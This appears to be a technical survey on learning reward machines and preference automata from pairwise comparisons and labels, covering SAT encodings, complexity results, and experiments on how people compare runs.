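Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on 14 tasks from the reward-machine literature. Four are set in an office and include patrolling a set of rooms and collecting and delivering both coffee and mail. The other ten are set in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, where the agent gathers materials and makes tools in a fixed order while avoiding hazards. A program acted as the teacher, and REMAP ran 100 times on each task. With exact equivalence queries, REMAP always found the correct machine.

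If the final table holds N different traces, the number of comparisons closely follows 0.2114 N ln N (R² = 0.993). For 1,000 traces, the formula gives about 1,460 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 499,500. L* would need 1,000 values. Quicksort needs about 2N ln N comparisons on average when all items differ, roughly ten times as many as the formula gives. The formula's count is probably lower because these tasks have few possible rewards, so most traces tie.

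A second version replaces the exact equivalence query with a test on random traces. To keep the error rate at or below ε with probability at least 1 − d, the teacher tests at least (1/ε)(ln(1/d) + k ln 2) traces for the k-th proposal. With ε and d both 0.05, that is 74 traces for the first proposal and 199 for the tenth. As the number of test traces grew, the fraction of runs that found the correct machine approached 1 on all 14 tasks, and the loss in reward for agents trained on the learned machines went to zero.

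However, the guarantee covers only traces drawn from the same distribution as the tests. In the experiments, trace lengths followed a geometric distribution and labels were equally likely, so the tests could easily miss a mistake that appears only after a long, specific sequence. The teacher's answers were also always consistent, and Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent answers and more realistic models of preference to future work.

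### Outcomes that cannot be ranked

A person may have no answer when asked whether one outcome is better than another. Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of a robot bee that pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids on a limited battery. Its supervisor distinguishes four outcomes:

- Best: tulips first, then at least one other type.
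- In between: two types, starting with daisies or orchids.
- Also in between: only tulips.
- Worst: nothing, only daisies or only orchids.

The supervisor considers the two middle outcomes *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. The robot therefore cannot substitute one for the other in every further comparison, as it could if they were tied.

A *preference automaton* represents such judgements. It has the states and transitions of a Moore machine, a finite set of ranks O, a function λ that gives each state a rank, and a partial order on the ranks, which may leave some pairs unordered. If v ends in state i and w in state j, there are four cases:

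| Ranks of the end states | Comparison |
|---|---|
| λ(i) = λ(j) | v and w tie |
| λ(i) above λ(j) | v ≻ w |
| λ(j) above λ(i) | w ≻ v |
| neither equal nor ordered | v and w are incomparable |

A constraint solver can also use the fourth answer, "incomparable". Under this reading, it means that the two traces' end states have different ranks, neither above the other, so the traces can't share an end state. The same answer gives Shah and colleagues' learner no information.

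One number per state cannot represent incomparability, because any two different numbers have an order. Several numbers per state can, if one outcome counts as better than another only when none of its numbers is lower and at least one is higher. Two numbers are enough for the bee example, with (1, 1) for the best outcome, (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the middle ones, and (0, 0) for the worst. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites a proof that finding the fewest numbers needed to represent a finite partial order is NP-hard. Turning a learned preference automaton into rewards can therefore be a difficult problem in itself.

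### Why the smallest preference automaton is hard to find

Rahmani and Fu prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some preference automaton with at most k states fits a list of comparisons. The problem is in NP because checking a proposed automaton only requires running every trace through it and looking up the ranks.

The hardness proof uses the same translation from Gold's pass/fail problem as before, with every passing trace better than every failing one, but adds ties among all passing traces and among all failing traces. Each group then has a single rank, so the accepting states are those with the higher rank, and no threshold is needed.

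### Learning by merging

Because of this result, Rahmani and Fu use a polynomial-time algorithm instead of searching for the smallest automaton with a solver. Their algorithm does not guarantee a minimal automaton on arbitrary data. It first groups traces connected by a series of ties, and each group becomes a rank. The strict comparisons then order the ranks. Finally, it builds the prefix tree and goes through the nodes from the shortest prefix to the longest, trying to merge each with an earlier one.

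If two merged nodes have different successors on the same label, those successors must also merge to keep the automaton deterministic. The algorithm rejects a merge if it, or any merge it forces, would join two nodes with different ranks. Nodes that appear in no comparison have no rank yet and can merge with any node.

On the running example, the algorithm first merges ε with a, which forces it to merge b with ab and ba with aba. None of these merges joins two different ranks, so the algorithm keeps them. It then rejects several further merges before joining abab to the state that contains ε. The resulting automaton has three states, and the chain abab ≻ ab ≻ ba proves without a solver that no smaller one exists. However, this automaton is as unconvincing as the earlier solution, since it gives a robot that does nothing the same rank as one that makes two deliveries.

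The algorithm also draws conclusions from missing comparisons. If no series of ties connects two traces, it gives them different ranks, and if no strict answers order those ranks, it treats the traces as incomparable. An explicit answer of "incomparable" therefore has the same effect as a missing comparison. With few comparisons, the algorithm may reject merges that the true automaton would allow and return too many states. A solver could instead leave the relation between such traces open.

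### When the data are sufficient

Rahmani and Fu define a *characteristic sample*, a set of comparisons rich enough for their algorithm to recover the smallest automaton equivalent to the true one. It must meet four conditions:

- The prefixes of the compared traces cover every transition of the true automaton.
- Whenever a state's shortest prefix and a prefix that ends in a different state could be confused, the sample contains a common continuation that leads them to different ranks.
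- At least one compared trace ends in every state.
- The answers and what follows from them by transitivity give the correct relation between any two compared traces.

The smallest automaton can then be found in polynomial time. This is consistent with the NP-completeness result, which covers arbitrary lists of comparisons. But no one can check the first three conditions without knowing the true automaton, so in practice a user would not know whether the guarantee applies.

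In the bee experiment, Rahmani and Fu knew the true automaton. They generated random traces by adding each type of flower with probability 0.25 and stopping with probability 0.25, which gives three flowers on average. They then compared every trace with a third or a half of the traces in the sample. The table shows how many of ten samples led to the correct automaton.

| Traces in the sample | Each compared with a third | Each compared with a half |
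|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 |
| 200 | 6 | 9 |
| 300 | 3 | 7 |
| 400 | 4 | 10 |
| 500 | 4 | 9 |
| 600 | 8 | 9 |
| 700 | 9 | 10 |

Some samples succeeded without being characteristic, including three with 100 traces in each experiment, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. When each trace was compared with only a third of the others, every sample of 300 or more traces that was not characteristic failed because of the fourth condition. The traces were varied enough, but there were too few comparisons to connect them.

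Computing took only about 40 seconds for the largest samples in the second experiment, but the method demanded a lot of the teacher. Comparing each of 200 traces with half of the others takes at least about 10,000 comparisons, even though a machine with six states is enough for the bee's four outcomes if a third type of flower changes nothing. Rahmani and Fu leave for future work a learner that selects its own pairs and one that can add new comparisons without starting again.

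## Reading a comparison as evidence about task acceptance

On the final-outcome reading, every strict preference puts two traces in different states, so a teacher who draws fine distinctions makes the machine large. Suppose a teacher in the office dislikes delay and prefers "coffee, office" to "office, coffee, office", which she prefers to a trip with two wasted visits to the office. Each further wasted visit lengthens the chain of preferences and adds a state, although the task is still to deliver coffee.

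Under the acceptance reading, each comparison supports a weaker conclusion. This reading assumes a task is either done or not, and that the teacher never prefers a failed run to a successful one. She can still rank the successes by speed and the failures by how much they broke, but the machine doesn't have to reproduce those rankings. All the successful trips above can end in the same accepting state.

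This reading suits someone who wants a description of the task, separate from the teacher's preferences about how an agent carries it out. Such descriptions also combine easily with rules known in advance, because a trace meets two specifications exactly when both automata accept it.

### From the rule to a clause

Shah and colleagues call a ranking *membership-respecting* if it never places a trace outside the task's set of successes above, or level with, a trace inside it. Write φ(x) = 1 if trace x fulfils the task and φ(x) = 0 if it fails. For every pair of traces x and y, the rule is

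if y is at least as good as x, then φ(x) ≤ φ(y).

So if x succeeds, y must succeed too. For example, suppose someone prefers shorter paths through a maze and counts a path as a success if it is short enough. Their judgements follow this rule wherever the cut-off lies.

To turn the rule into a clause, suppose v ≻ w, and let v end in state i and w in state j. The variable z(i) from the pass/fail encoding is true if state i accepts, so the machine accepts v exactly when z(i) is true, and w exactly when z(j) is true. The rule then says that z(j) implies z(i). This should apply only if the two traces really do end in those states, which the shared x variables record:

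if x(w,j) and x(v,i), then z(j) implies z(i).

As a clause, this is ¬x(w,j) ∨ ¬x(v,i) ∨ ¬z(j) ∨ z(i). The end states aren't fixed in advance, so the encoding needs one such clause for every pair of states, or n² for each comparison. When i and j are the same state, the clause contains both z(i) and ¬z(i) and is always true, so two traces in a strict comparison can end in the same state.

Shah and colleagues give this encoding in an appendix, as an extension of the pass/fail encodings of Heule and Verwer and of Ulyantsev and colleagues. The QUINTIC paper by Hsiung and colleagues describes Shah and colleagues' method as passive learning by state merging from a teacher who ranks traces only by class. "Passive" is partly fair, since each solver call uses the answers collected so far, although the learner chooses its own questions. But the method relies on a SAT solver, as the REMAP paper by Hsiung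 and colleagues correctly says. The rule also lets a teacher strictly prefer one success to another, whereas a ranking by class would make them tie.

### One variable per trace

The n² clauses repeat the same implication for every possible pair of end states. A more compact version gives each trace v its own variable acc(v), true if the machine accepts v. Two linking clauses for each state i tie it to the machine:

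- ¬x(v,i) ∨ ¬acc(v) ∨ z(i)
- ¬x(v,i) ∨ acc(v) ∨ ¬z(i)

Together they make acc(v) equal to z(i), where i is the state v ends in. The comparison v ≻ w then needs only one clause, ¬acc(w) ∨ acc(v), regardless of the number of states.

With t traces and m comparisons, the total falls from n²m clauses to 2nt + m. For a ten-state machine with 200 traces and 10,000 comparisons, that is 14,000 clauses instead of a million. In the running example, with two states, three traces and two comparisons, the compact version is larger, at 14 clauses against 8. It saves clauses when each trace appears in many comparisons.

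The short clauses also let the solver propagate a verdict through a chain of comparisons before it assigns any states. If the teacher says that ba succeeds, the comparison ab ≻ ba makes acc(ab) true, and abab ≻ ab then makes acc(abab) true.

A tie means that each trace is at least as good as the other, so the implication holds in both directions and the two traces must have the same verdict. The answer "incomparable" adds no clause. The table shows which verdicts each answer allows.

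| Verdict on v | Verdict on w | v ≻ w | Tie | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| succeeds | succeeds | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| succeeds | fails | allowed | ruled out | allowed |
| fails | succeeds | ruled out | ruled out | allowed |
| fails | fails | allowed | allowed | allowed |

A tie is thus more informative than a strict preference, because it rules out two combinations instead of one. It is also riskier, because a teacher who says "about the same" of a narrow success and a near miss breaks the rule, even though the answer may be sensible.

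### Why comparisons are not enough

On this reading, a one-state machine that accepts everything satisfies every comparison, and so does one that rejects everything. Any list of comparisons, including the running example's ab ≻ ba and abab ≻ ab, therefore has a one-state solution. Such a machine is useless as a reward machine because it gives an agent no reason to prefer one behaviour to another.

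The comparisons still rule out some assignments of success and failure. Three traces allow eight assignments, and the chain abab ≻ ab ≻ ba leaves four, because a trace can succeed only if every trace preferred to it also succeeds. Preferring abab to ab is compatible with wanting one delivery, in which case ab succeeds, or two, in which case only abab does.

To settle this, the learner needs *labels*, the answers to membership queries. It needs at least one success and one failure, because a machine that accepts everything fits any set of successes. Suppose the teacher says that ab succeeds and ba fails. The comparison then implies that abab also succeeds, and the machine needs more than one state. With two states, 6 of the 16 transition tables can separate ab and abab from ba. Each of the six accepts the empty trace or the trace b, so it counts doing nothing, or visiting the office without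 coffee, as a success.

Labelling both the empty trace and b as failures would raise the minimum to three states. One solution is the machine that waits for coffee, then for the office, and then accepts permanently. The teacher could instead say that the empty trace, b and ba all tie, since none of them delivers anything. Because ba is already labelled a failure, the other two would then count as failures without further labels.

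The same thing happens on a larger scale with the comparisons that Rahmani and Fu construct in their hardness proof. On the acceptance reading, a one-state machine fits them all, but labelling one passing trace and one failing trace determines every other verdict, because the traces within each group are tied.

Comparisons help most when the teacher can rank every trace. If 1,000 traces are in order from worst to best, there are 1,001 places where success could begin, and a binary search finds the right one with at most 10 labels. If the teacher finds every pair incomparable, the comparison queries provide no help.

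A stricter rule would assume that the preferred trace always succeeds and the other always fails. No machine of any size can satisfy this rule on the running example, because the first comparison requires it to accept ab, the second requires it to reject ab, and a trace ends in one state, which either accepts or rejects. The same contradiction arises whenever a trace is the better one in one comparison and the worse one in another. The stricter rule only works if the teacher never compares two successes or two failures, and each comparison is then equivalent to a pair of labels.

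### Choosing between a label and a comparison

Shah and colleagues' learner can use either label queries or comparison queries. It assumes a fixed level of effort for each kind of answer, so someone who finds labels harder to give can set their effort at, say, four times that of comparisons. In each round, it takes up to two candidate machines that fit all the answers so far, along with a few traces on which they differ. From these traces, it picks the label query and the comparison query that would each leave the fewest of its sampled candidates in the worst case.

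The learner then uses a *bandit* algorithm to decide which of the two to ask. Such an algorithm chooses repeatedly between options whose payoffs it can learn only by trying them. The loss from a query is its cost multiplied by the fraction of candidates that remain after the answer. The algorithm combines advice based on the worst possible answer with advice based on past losses. Past losses matter because the learner can't know in advance how often its teacher will say "incomparable".

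If one candidate accepts x but not y, and the other accepts y but not x, comparing x and y rules out at least one candidate unless the answer is "incomparable". When one candidate accepts everything the other does and more, even an answer other than "incomparable" may rule out neither. So Shah and colleagues' proof that the search almost surely ends relies on a minimum probability of asking a label query that separates two candidates.

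### The robot task

In the main experiment on automata, a robot moves over coloured tiles. It already knows that it must avoid lava and reach a recharging tile, but it has to learn that after touching water it must visit a drying tile before it recharges. A program acts as the teacher, using a randomly generated membership-respecting ranking in which about a tenth of pairs are incomparable. When the learner proposes a wrong machine, the teacher returns a random trace on which that machine is wrong.

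Shah and colleagues fixed the penalty for each comparison query at 1 and repeatedly doubled the penalty for each label query. The learner then used fewer labels and more comparisons, with an average of 2.03 extra comparisons for each label saved. At that rate, replacing labels with comparisons is worthwhile if a label is more than about twice as much trouble for the teacher as a comparison.

Shah and colleagues also ran a version of L*, which uses no comparisons, on the same task. It needed two equivalence queries and 11 labels that the robot's prior knowledge couldn't supply. Their own learner asked more questions in total, but it needed fewer than 11 labels when the cost of a label was set to 4. The teacher's answers took no effort and were always correct, so the experiment measures how many questions the learner asks and doesn't test whether people find a mixture of labels and comparisons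 easier.

### The seven Tomita languages

The number of comparisons needed to save one label varies a lot between tasks. Shah and colleagues also tested the learner on the Tomita languages, seven small pass/fail tasks over two symbols that have served as a benchmark since 1982. The baseline was the same learner without comparisons. The table gives averages over 20 trials, with a label weighted eight times as heavily as a comparison, and the last column shows the number of comparisons used per label saved.

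| Language | Labels, without comparisons | Labels, with comparisons | Comparisons | Comparisons per label saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 12.1 |

The learner needed fewer labels on every language when it could use comparisons, but a label has only eight times the weight of a comparison here. On languages 4 and 7, it used more than eight comparisons for each label saved, so by its own measure it would have done better with labels alone. When labels and comparisons have equal weight, it made more queries than the baseline on all seven languages. The number of equivalence queries was the same with and without comparisons.

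Shah and colleagues designed the teacher's ranking for this experiment by hand. Among failures, the teacher preferred the trace that took longer to reach a state from which success is impossible. If neither trace had reached such a state, it preferred the one with the longer accepted prefix. Among successes, it preferred the trace that stayed successful under more of the four possible two-label extensions. A ranking like this contains information about the machine's structure, but the acceptance clause encodes only that a failure can't outrank a success.

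### Larger machines

Two further experiments varied the size of the target. The first uses only one label, and the machine checks the length of the trace modulo k, which takes k states. The second generalises the fourth Tomita language, which contains the strings with at most two 0s in a row. Allowing at most n in a row takes n + 2 states. The figures are averages over ten trials.

| Task | States | Labels / comparisons, equal cost | Labels / comparisons, label cost 8 |
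|---|---|---|---|
| Length modulo k | 5 | 2.2 / 1.2 | 1.0 / 2.9 |
| | 10 | 5.7 / 3.6 | 3.9 / 10.9 |
| | 20 | 9.4 / 7.4 | 3.7 / 17.8 |
| | 40 | 18.7 / 7.8 | 11.3 / 31.4 |
| Limited runs of 0s | 3 | 7.3 / 3.1 | 5.1 / 34.1 |
| | 4 | 12.5 / 10.5 | 6.8 / 84.3 |
| | 5 | 23.3 / 14.3 | 17.9 / 147.2 |
| | 6 | 32.4 / 34.6 | 23.6 / 218.6 |

The number of states alone is a poor predictor of how many questions a teacher will have to answer. A 40-state target in the first task took fewer questions than a six-state target in the second. With a single label, the reachable states form a line, and the only choice is which state the last one leads back to. Forty states therefore allow only 40 transition tables, if tables that differ only in state numbering count as one. With two labels, even two states allow 12 tables.

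Much of the learner's information in the first task came from equivalence queries. It made an average of 6.4 for targets with 5 states, 9.1 for 10, 9.9 for 20 and 22.6 for 40. Each counterexample also gives the learner a label, because there are only two possible verdicts and the proposed machine's was wrong. For the 40-state target, the learner got more labels this way than by asking for them. A person who couldn't check a whole machine would have to supply that information in another way.

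### Finding contradictory answers

When a teacher makes mistakes, there may be no machine that fits the answers. Shah and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. The teacher's ranking may be internally inconsistent, for example because it contains a cycle, or it may conflict with the task because the teacher prefers a failure to a success.

The first kind, a cycle, is harmless to the acceptance clauses because it only forces the traces on it to have the same verdict, as if they all tied. On the other two readings, a cycle rules out every machine. Shah and colleagues point out that a learner can still find such cycles by drawing the ranking as a graph.

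The comparisons form a graph, with an arrow from trace w to trace v whenever v is at least as good as w. The teacher's answers contradict each other exactly when a path of arrows leads from a trace labelled a success to one labelled a failure. If there is no such path, the learner can mark every trace reachable from a labelled success as a success and the rest as failures. A machine shaped like the prefix tree can classify the traces this way, so the upward search through state counts is certain to end.

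For automata, Shah and colleagues find the conflicting answers with an *unsatisfiable core*, a subset of the constraints that cannot all be satisfied together. A common way to get one is to give each answer a switch variable that turns on its clauses. The solver runs with all the switches on and, if it finds a contradiction, returns a set of switches used to derive it.

If the teacher gives the two comparisons of the running example, then says that ba succeeds and abab fails, the answers contradict each other. The success of ba implies that ab succeeds, which implies that abab succeeds, so the core contains all four answers. At least one must be wrong, but the core isn't enough to tell which, because withdrawing any one of them removes the contradiction. Shah and colleagues' implementation drops the answers that caused the violation, which can discard correct ones. They note that a learner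 could instead alert the teacher and ask for a correction. In a test on the sixth Tomita language, the number of queries rose with the error rate because the learner had to replace the answers it had dropped.

A core from the full formula can also contain correct answers. If ab succeeds and ba fails, the formula for one state is unsatisfiable and the core contains both labels, even though they are correct and the learner should add a state. To avoid this, a learner can first check the labels and comparisons using only the acc variables, because a contradiction there can't come from having too few states.

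Ulyantsev and colleagues handle wrong labels by giving each labelled trace v a variable f(v) that, when true, switches off the trace's label clauses. They allow at most K of these variables to be true, and the solver determines which labels to ignore while it searches for a machine. A comparison could have such a variable too, with the clause ¬acc(w) ∨ acc(v) ∨ f.

The user has to choose K, and on this reading a large K allows the trivial machines again. If the teacher has labelled K or fewer traces as failures, the solver can treat all those labels as mistakes and return a one-state machine that accepts everything. In a 2004 competition on noisy data that Ulyantsev and colleagues use as their model, K was 10% of the labels. At that rate, a teacher who labels 100 runs would have to report more than ten failures before the solver needed to try a second state.

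## Which reading fits the comparisons people give

In the running example, the size of the machine depends on which reading of the two answers, ab ≻ ba and abab ≻ ab, the learner uses.

| Reading | Fewest states | A machine of that size |
|---|---|---|
| Summed rewards, no discounting | 2 | pays for each b that directly follows an a |
| Summed rewards, γ = 0.9 | 1 | pays for every a |
| Final outcome | 3 | ranks a lone b level with abab |
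| Acceptance, without labels | 1 | accepts every trace |
| Strict acceptance | no solution | would have to both accept and reject ab |

The two answers give no reason to prefer one row over another. There is still some basis for choosing, because some of the readings contain others and people have been observed comparing runs.

### How the readings relate

Any final-outcome machine becomes a summed-reward machine with the same states if each transition's reward is the next state's output minus the current state's. Without discounting, both machines rank traces the same way. The reverse conversion can fail because a summed-reward machine's returns can grow without limit, while a finite final-outcome machine has only finitely many outputs.

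Strict acceptance is a special case of the final-outcome reading, with output 1 for accepting states and 0 for the rest. Ordinary acceptance also follows from that reading if every state whose output reaches a chosen threshold is accepted. If v ≻ w, then v has the higher final output, so v is accepted whenever w is. Any labels must also fit the threshold, so every labelled success must rank above every labelled failure.

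Reducing a ranking by return to pass and fail doesn't always make it representable by a finite automaton either. Suppose a one-state machine gives a reward of +1 for a and −1 for b, so that the return of a trace is its number of a's minus its number of b's, and a trace passes if its return is at least 0. For any k < m, appending m b's to m a's gives a return of 0, which passes, while appending them to k a's gives k − m, which fails. An automaton that classifies both traces correctly must therefore be in different states after k a's and after m a's. Since this holds for every k < m, the automaton would need infinitely many states, so the set of passing traces is not *regular*.

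This matters for the acceptance reading because preferences based on total cost obey its rule wherever the cut-off lies, as in the maze example of Shah and colleagues. A teacher with the +1/−1 reward in mind would never break that rule, yet no finite automaton exists for the learner to find. The learner would fit some machine to each batch of labels and comparisons, and would keep having to add states as later batches arrived.

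The difficulty comes from allowing both positive and negative rewards. If all rewards are whole numbers of at least 0 and the threshold is a positive whole number θ, an automaton only has to track the total reward up to θ. A reward machine with n states then gives an acceptance automaton with at most nθ + 1 states. For the two-state delivery machine and a target of two deliveries, the bound is five states.

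### Comparisons that tell the readings apart

A prefix-tree machine can fit any finite list of comparisons that contains no cycle, on both the summed-reward and the final-outcome reading, so no such list can refute either reading by itself. A test also has to assume either a limit on the machine's number of states or that some sequence of events starts and ends in the same state. The acceptance reading is easier to refute, because one preference for a labelled failure over a labelled success is enough. A good test would be to ask people to compare a near miss with a very clumsy success.

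The table shows what each reading implies for three kinds of pair. In it, c is a step that gives a small negative reward and changes nothing else, such as a walk down an empty corridor. The first two rows assume that the added events return the machine to the state it was in before them.

| Pair | Summed rewards | Final outcome | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a rewarded loop: ab, abab | abab is better | tie | any strict answer |
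| Append a step: ab, abc | ab is better | tie | any strict answer |
| Reorder events: aabb, abab | tie if there is one state and no discounting | tie if both end in the same state | any strict answer if both succeed or both fail |

**Repeating a loop.** Suppose the teacher keeps preferring the trace that repeats a loop one more time. The two-state delivery machine fits all of these answers on the summed-reward reading, but the final-outcome reading requires another state for each answer.

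A teacher who stops wanting more deliveries is harder to classify. Suppose each delivery up to the m-th is an improvement and later ones make no difference. On the summed-reward reading, the machine rewards the m-th delivery and nothing after that. It can't then return to a state it occupied before any of the first m deliveries, because from there it would eventually give reward again. So it needs at least m + 1 states. The final-outcome reading also needs at least m + 1, one for each level of satisfaction, so this teacher's comparisons may not distinguish the two readings, whereas those of a teacher who always wants another delivery do.

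If appending c to the trace ab leaves the state unchanged, a strict preference for ab over abc counts against the final-outcome reading. A tie between ab and abc counts against a summed reward with a penalty per step. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, by Knox and colleagues, gives another reason to compare traces of unequal length. Adding a constant to every reward changes the undiscounted returns of two equally long traces by the same amount, so no comparison between them can detect it. In a task that gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, raising the reward to +1 per step leaves those comparisons unchanged, but the best behaviour is now to avoid the goal.

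Comparing traces that contain the same events in different orders can distinguish a need for memory from a preference for earlier rewards. With discounting, a one-state machine can explain ab ≻ ba only if a has a higher reward than b. That machine would also rank aabb above abab, because the two traces differ only in the order of their middle labels and aabb has the a first. The delivery machine ranks abab higher because it contains two deliveries and aabb contains one. Together, ab ≻ ba and abab ≻ aabb therefore rule out every one-state machine on the summed-reward reading, whatever the discount factor.

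Some of the teacher's answers fit neither the summed-reward nor the final-outcome reading. If two runs both produce the trace "coffee, office" and the teacher prefers the one with the smoother route, the learner receives a strict preference between a trace and itself. Adding states to the machine can't resolve this, so the event labels must be changed to distinguish the two runs.

### People comparing parts of runs

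The experiments on automaton learners show that a method works when its assumption about the teacher is true. They can't show which reading people follow, because the simulated teachers of Hsiung and colleagues and Shah and colleagues obey the assumed reading. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) replaces the human teacher with an automaton by design. The automaton scores a run either by where it ended, using the subgoals completed and the distance left to the next one, or by summing a value for each transition.

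Knox and colleagues collected comparisons from people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who first learned to drive a delivery van on a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the total by a dollar or two per move. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of *segments*, short stretches of driving of equal length. After filtering, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained.

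The study compared the summed-reward model with the regret model, in which people prefer the segment that comes closer to the best possible driving. Each model's score is the average negative log of the probability it assigned to the actual answers, so lower is better.

| Model | Loss on held-out answers |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret fits the comparisons better than summed reward, but neither model predicts individual answers well. The losses mean that the typical probability given to a person's actual answer was roughly 0.54 under summed reward and 0.57 under regret, against 0.50 for a coin flip. In a separate test that held the difference in summed reward fixed, people's choices still had a correlation of about 0.3 with how much each segment had improved the van's prospects.

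When the researchers used the answers to learn reward functions, both models led to near-optimal driving given enough data, but the regret model did so more often with little data. They had collected a second batch of pairs solely to help the summed-reward model, which produced driving worse than random without it.

In a world without chance, the regret of a segment is

V(start) − [sum of rewards + V(end)],

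where V is the best total still obtainable from a given position. For two segments with the same start, the lower regret therefore belongs to the one with the higher sum of rewards plus V(end). That is a mixture of the summed-reward and final-outcome readings. Knox and colleagues illustrate it with a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has lost nothing so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

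Later work has mostly refined the V(end) term. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), Marklund and Van Roy use it to represent what the person believes will follow, which may be wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) adopts their model, in which the probability of a choice depends on the difference between the two segments in reward so far plus anticipated reward. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a measure between summed reward and regret, arguing that people favour the segment that ends nearer the goal when the sums are equal. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that people judging language models mentally extend an unfinished attempt towards its likely outcome.

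A learner on the summed-reward reading can absorb the extra term if V depends only on the machine's state. Changing each reward to

r(q,σ) + V(δ(q,σ)) − V(q)

makes the return equal to the old return plus V(end) − V(start), since the intermediate values of V cancel. The solver needs no additional states, but the rewards that fit the answers now measure how good each step was compared with the best available. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) is about this confusion. For finished runs it is harmless in principle, since V is 0 once a task is over and the ranking of complete runs stays the same.

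More often V depends on things the labels leave out. One run with the trace "coffee" may end one step from the office and another at the far end of the building, and a person would rank them differently. Showing people complete runs from a common start is safest for automaton learning, because the regret and summed-reward models then coincide if the environment is deterministic. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) relies on this to simulate human answers. It compares whole trajectories by summed reward but avoids doing so for shorter segments, citing the results of Knox and colleagues.

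Even so, people may care about things the reward omits. In a small robotics study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers could see each segment's return. In one kind of comparison, most of them still chose the segment with the lower return, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect.

### People judging whole experiences

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) ran a version of the appended-step test in *When More Pain is Preferred to Less*. In one trial, subjects held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In another, they held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to 15 °C, which most still found painful. When asked which trial to repeat, a significant majority chose the longer one.

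If each painful second has a negative reward, the longer trial must have the lower return. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) regard it as a matter of logic that additional misery makes an experience worse. Summing rewards over time follows this principle, but their subjects' overall judgements often violated it. The usual explanation is the *peak–end rule*, by which people judge an experience by its most intense moment and its last one and give little weight to its length. *Affective integration in climate change communication* cites a meta-analysis that found a strong and stable effect.

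A ranking of this kind suits the final-outcome reading well. With k levels of discomfort, a Moore machine needs to store only the worst level so far and the latest one, which takes at most k(k + 1)/2 states for traces of any length. Three states are enough for the two water temperatures. Staying longer at the same level does not change the state. *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks* similarly reports that a longer experience need not receive a different rating if its peak and end are the same.

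A summed-reward machine can also fit the cold-water choice by giving a positive reward for milder water after colder water. But those rewards would no longer describe how each moment felt, and a designer who assumed they did would conclude that the subjects enjoyed water at 15 °C.

The subjects in the cold-water experiment were remembering their own pain, whereas a teacher usually watches a robot and can watch it again. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) tries to weaken the peak–end rule's effect on video comparisons by playing both clips side by side, in a loop and without a time limit. That seems a sensible precaution for anyone using the summed-reward reading.

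### The wording of the question

People's answers also depend on what they are asked. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the same kind of delivery task and tried to move people towards one model or the other. Showing people each segment's return or regret worked for both models, with about 40 people per group. Teaching people to calculate return or regret also worked for both, with ten per group.

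When subjects applied that training to a new spaceship game, only the comparisons of those trained on summed reward shifted significantly. Even then, the regret model fitted the untrained group's comparisons better than the summed-reward model fitted those of the group trained on it. The researchers suspect that computing regret had tired the subjects trained to use it, although people seem to approximate regret without instruction.

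Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Compared with the neutral "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers significantly towards summed reward. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them towards regret, but not significantly. With nine people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

The distinction between outcomes and decisions matters most when chance is involved. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing, where a loss has a reward of −10. The gamble is worth taking if the reward for winning is 11, but not if it is 9. A teacher who compares returns ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so a solver can't determine from those rankings alone whether the agent should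 gamble. A teacher who compares decisions provides that information, because she prefers the gamble when the reward for winning is 11, even in runs where it lost.

That same teacher breaks the acceptance rule whenever she prefers a good decision that ends in failure to a lucky success. None of these human studies measures how often this happens. Knox and colleagues removed any subject who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, taking it as a sign of inattention or misunderstanding. The data they analysed therefore left out the clearest candidates for a violation.

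## Whether the smallest consistent machine is the right one

After choosing a reading, a learner still assumes that the consistent machine with the fewest states is the best guess at what the teacher wants. The summed-reward reading shows most clearly how this assumption can fail. Returns below are undiscounted unless a discount factor appears.

### The case for fewer states

There are fewer small machines than large ones, so it is less likely that a wrong one fits all the answers by accident. A machine that predicts more than 5% of randomly drawn comparisons wrongly fits m such comparisons with probability at most 0.95^m. With N candidate machines, the chance that any such machine fits them all is therefore at most N × 0.95^m. With two labels and rewards of 0 or 1, there are 256 two-state machines, and 167 comparisons bring this bound below 5%. For ten-state machines (counting renumbered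 copies separately), it takes 1,227 comparisons.

This argument depends on the number of candidates, not on their simplicity. Any list of 256 machines would have the same guarantee, as long as someone fixed the list before seeing the answers. Preferring few states is a convenient way to keep the list short, but it doesn't make the teacher's task simple.

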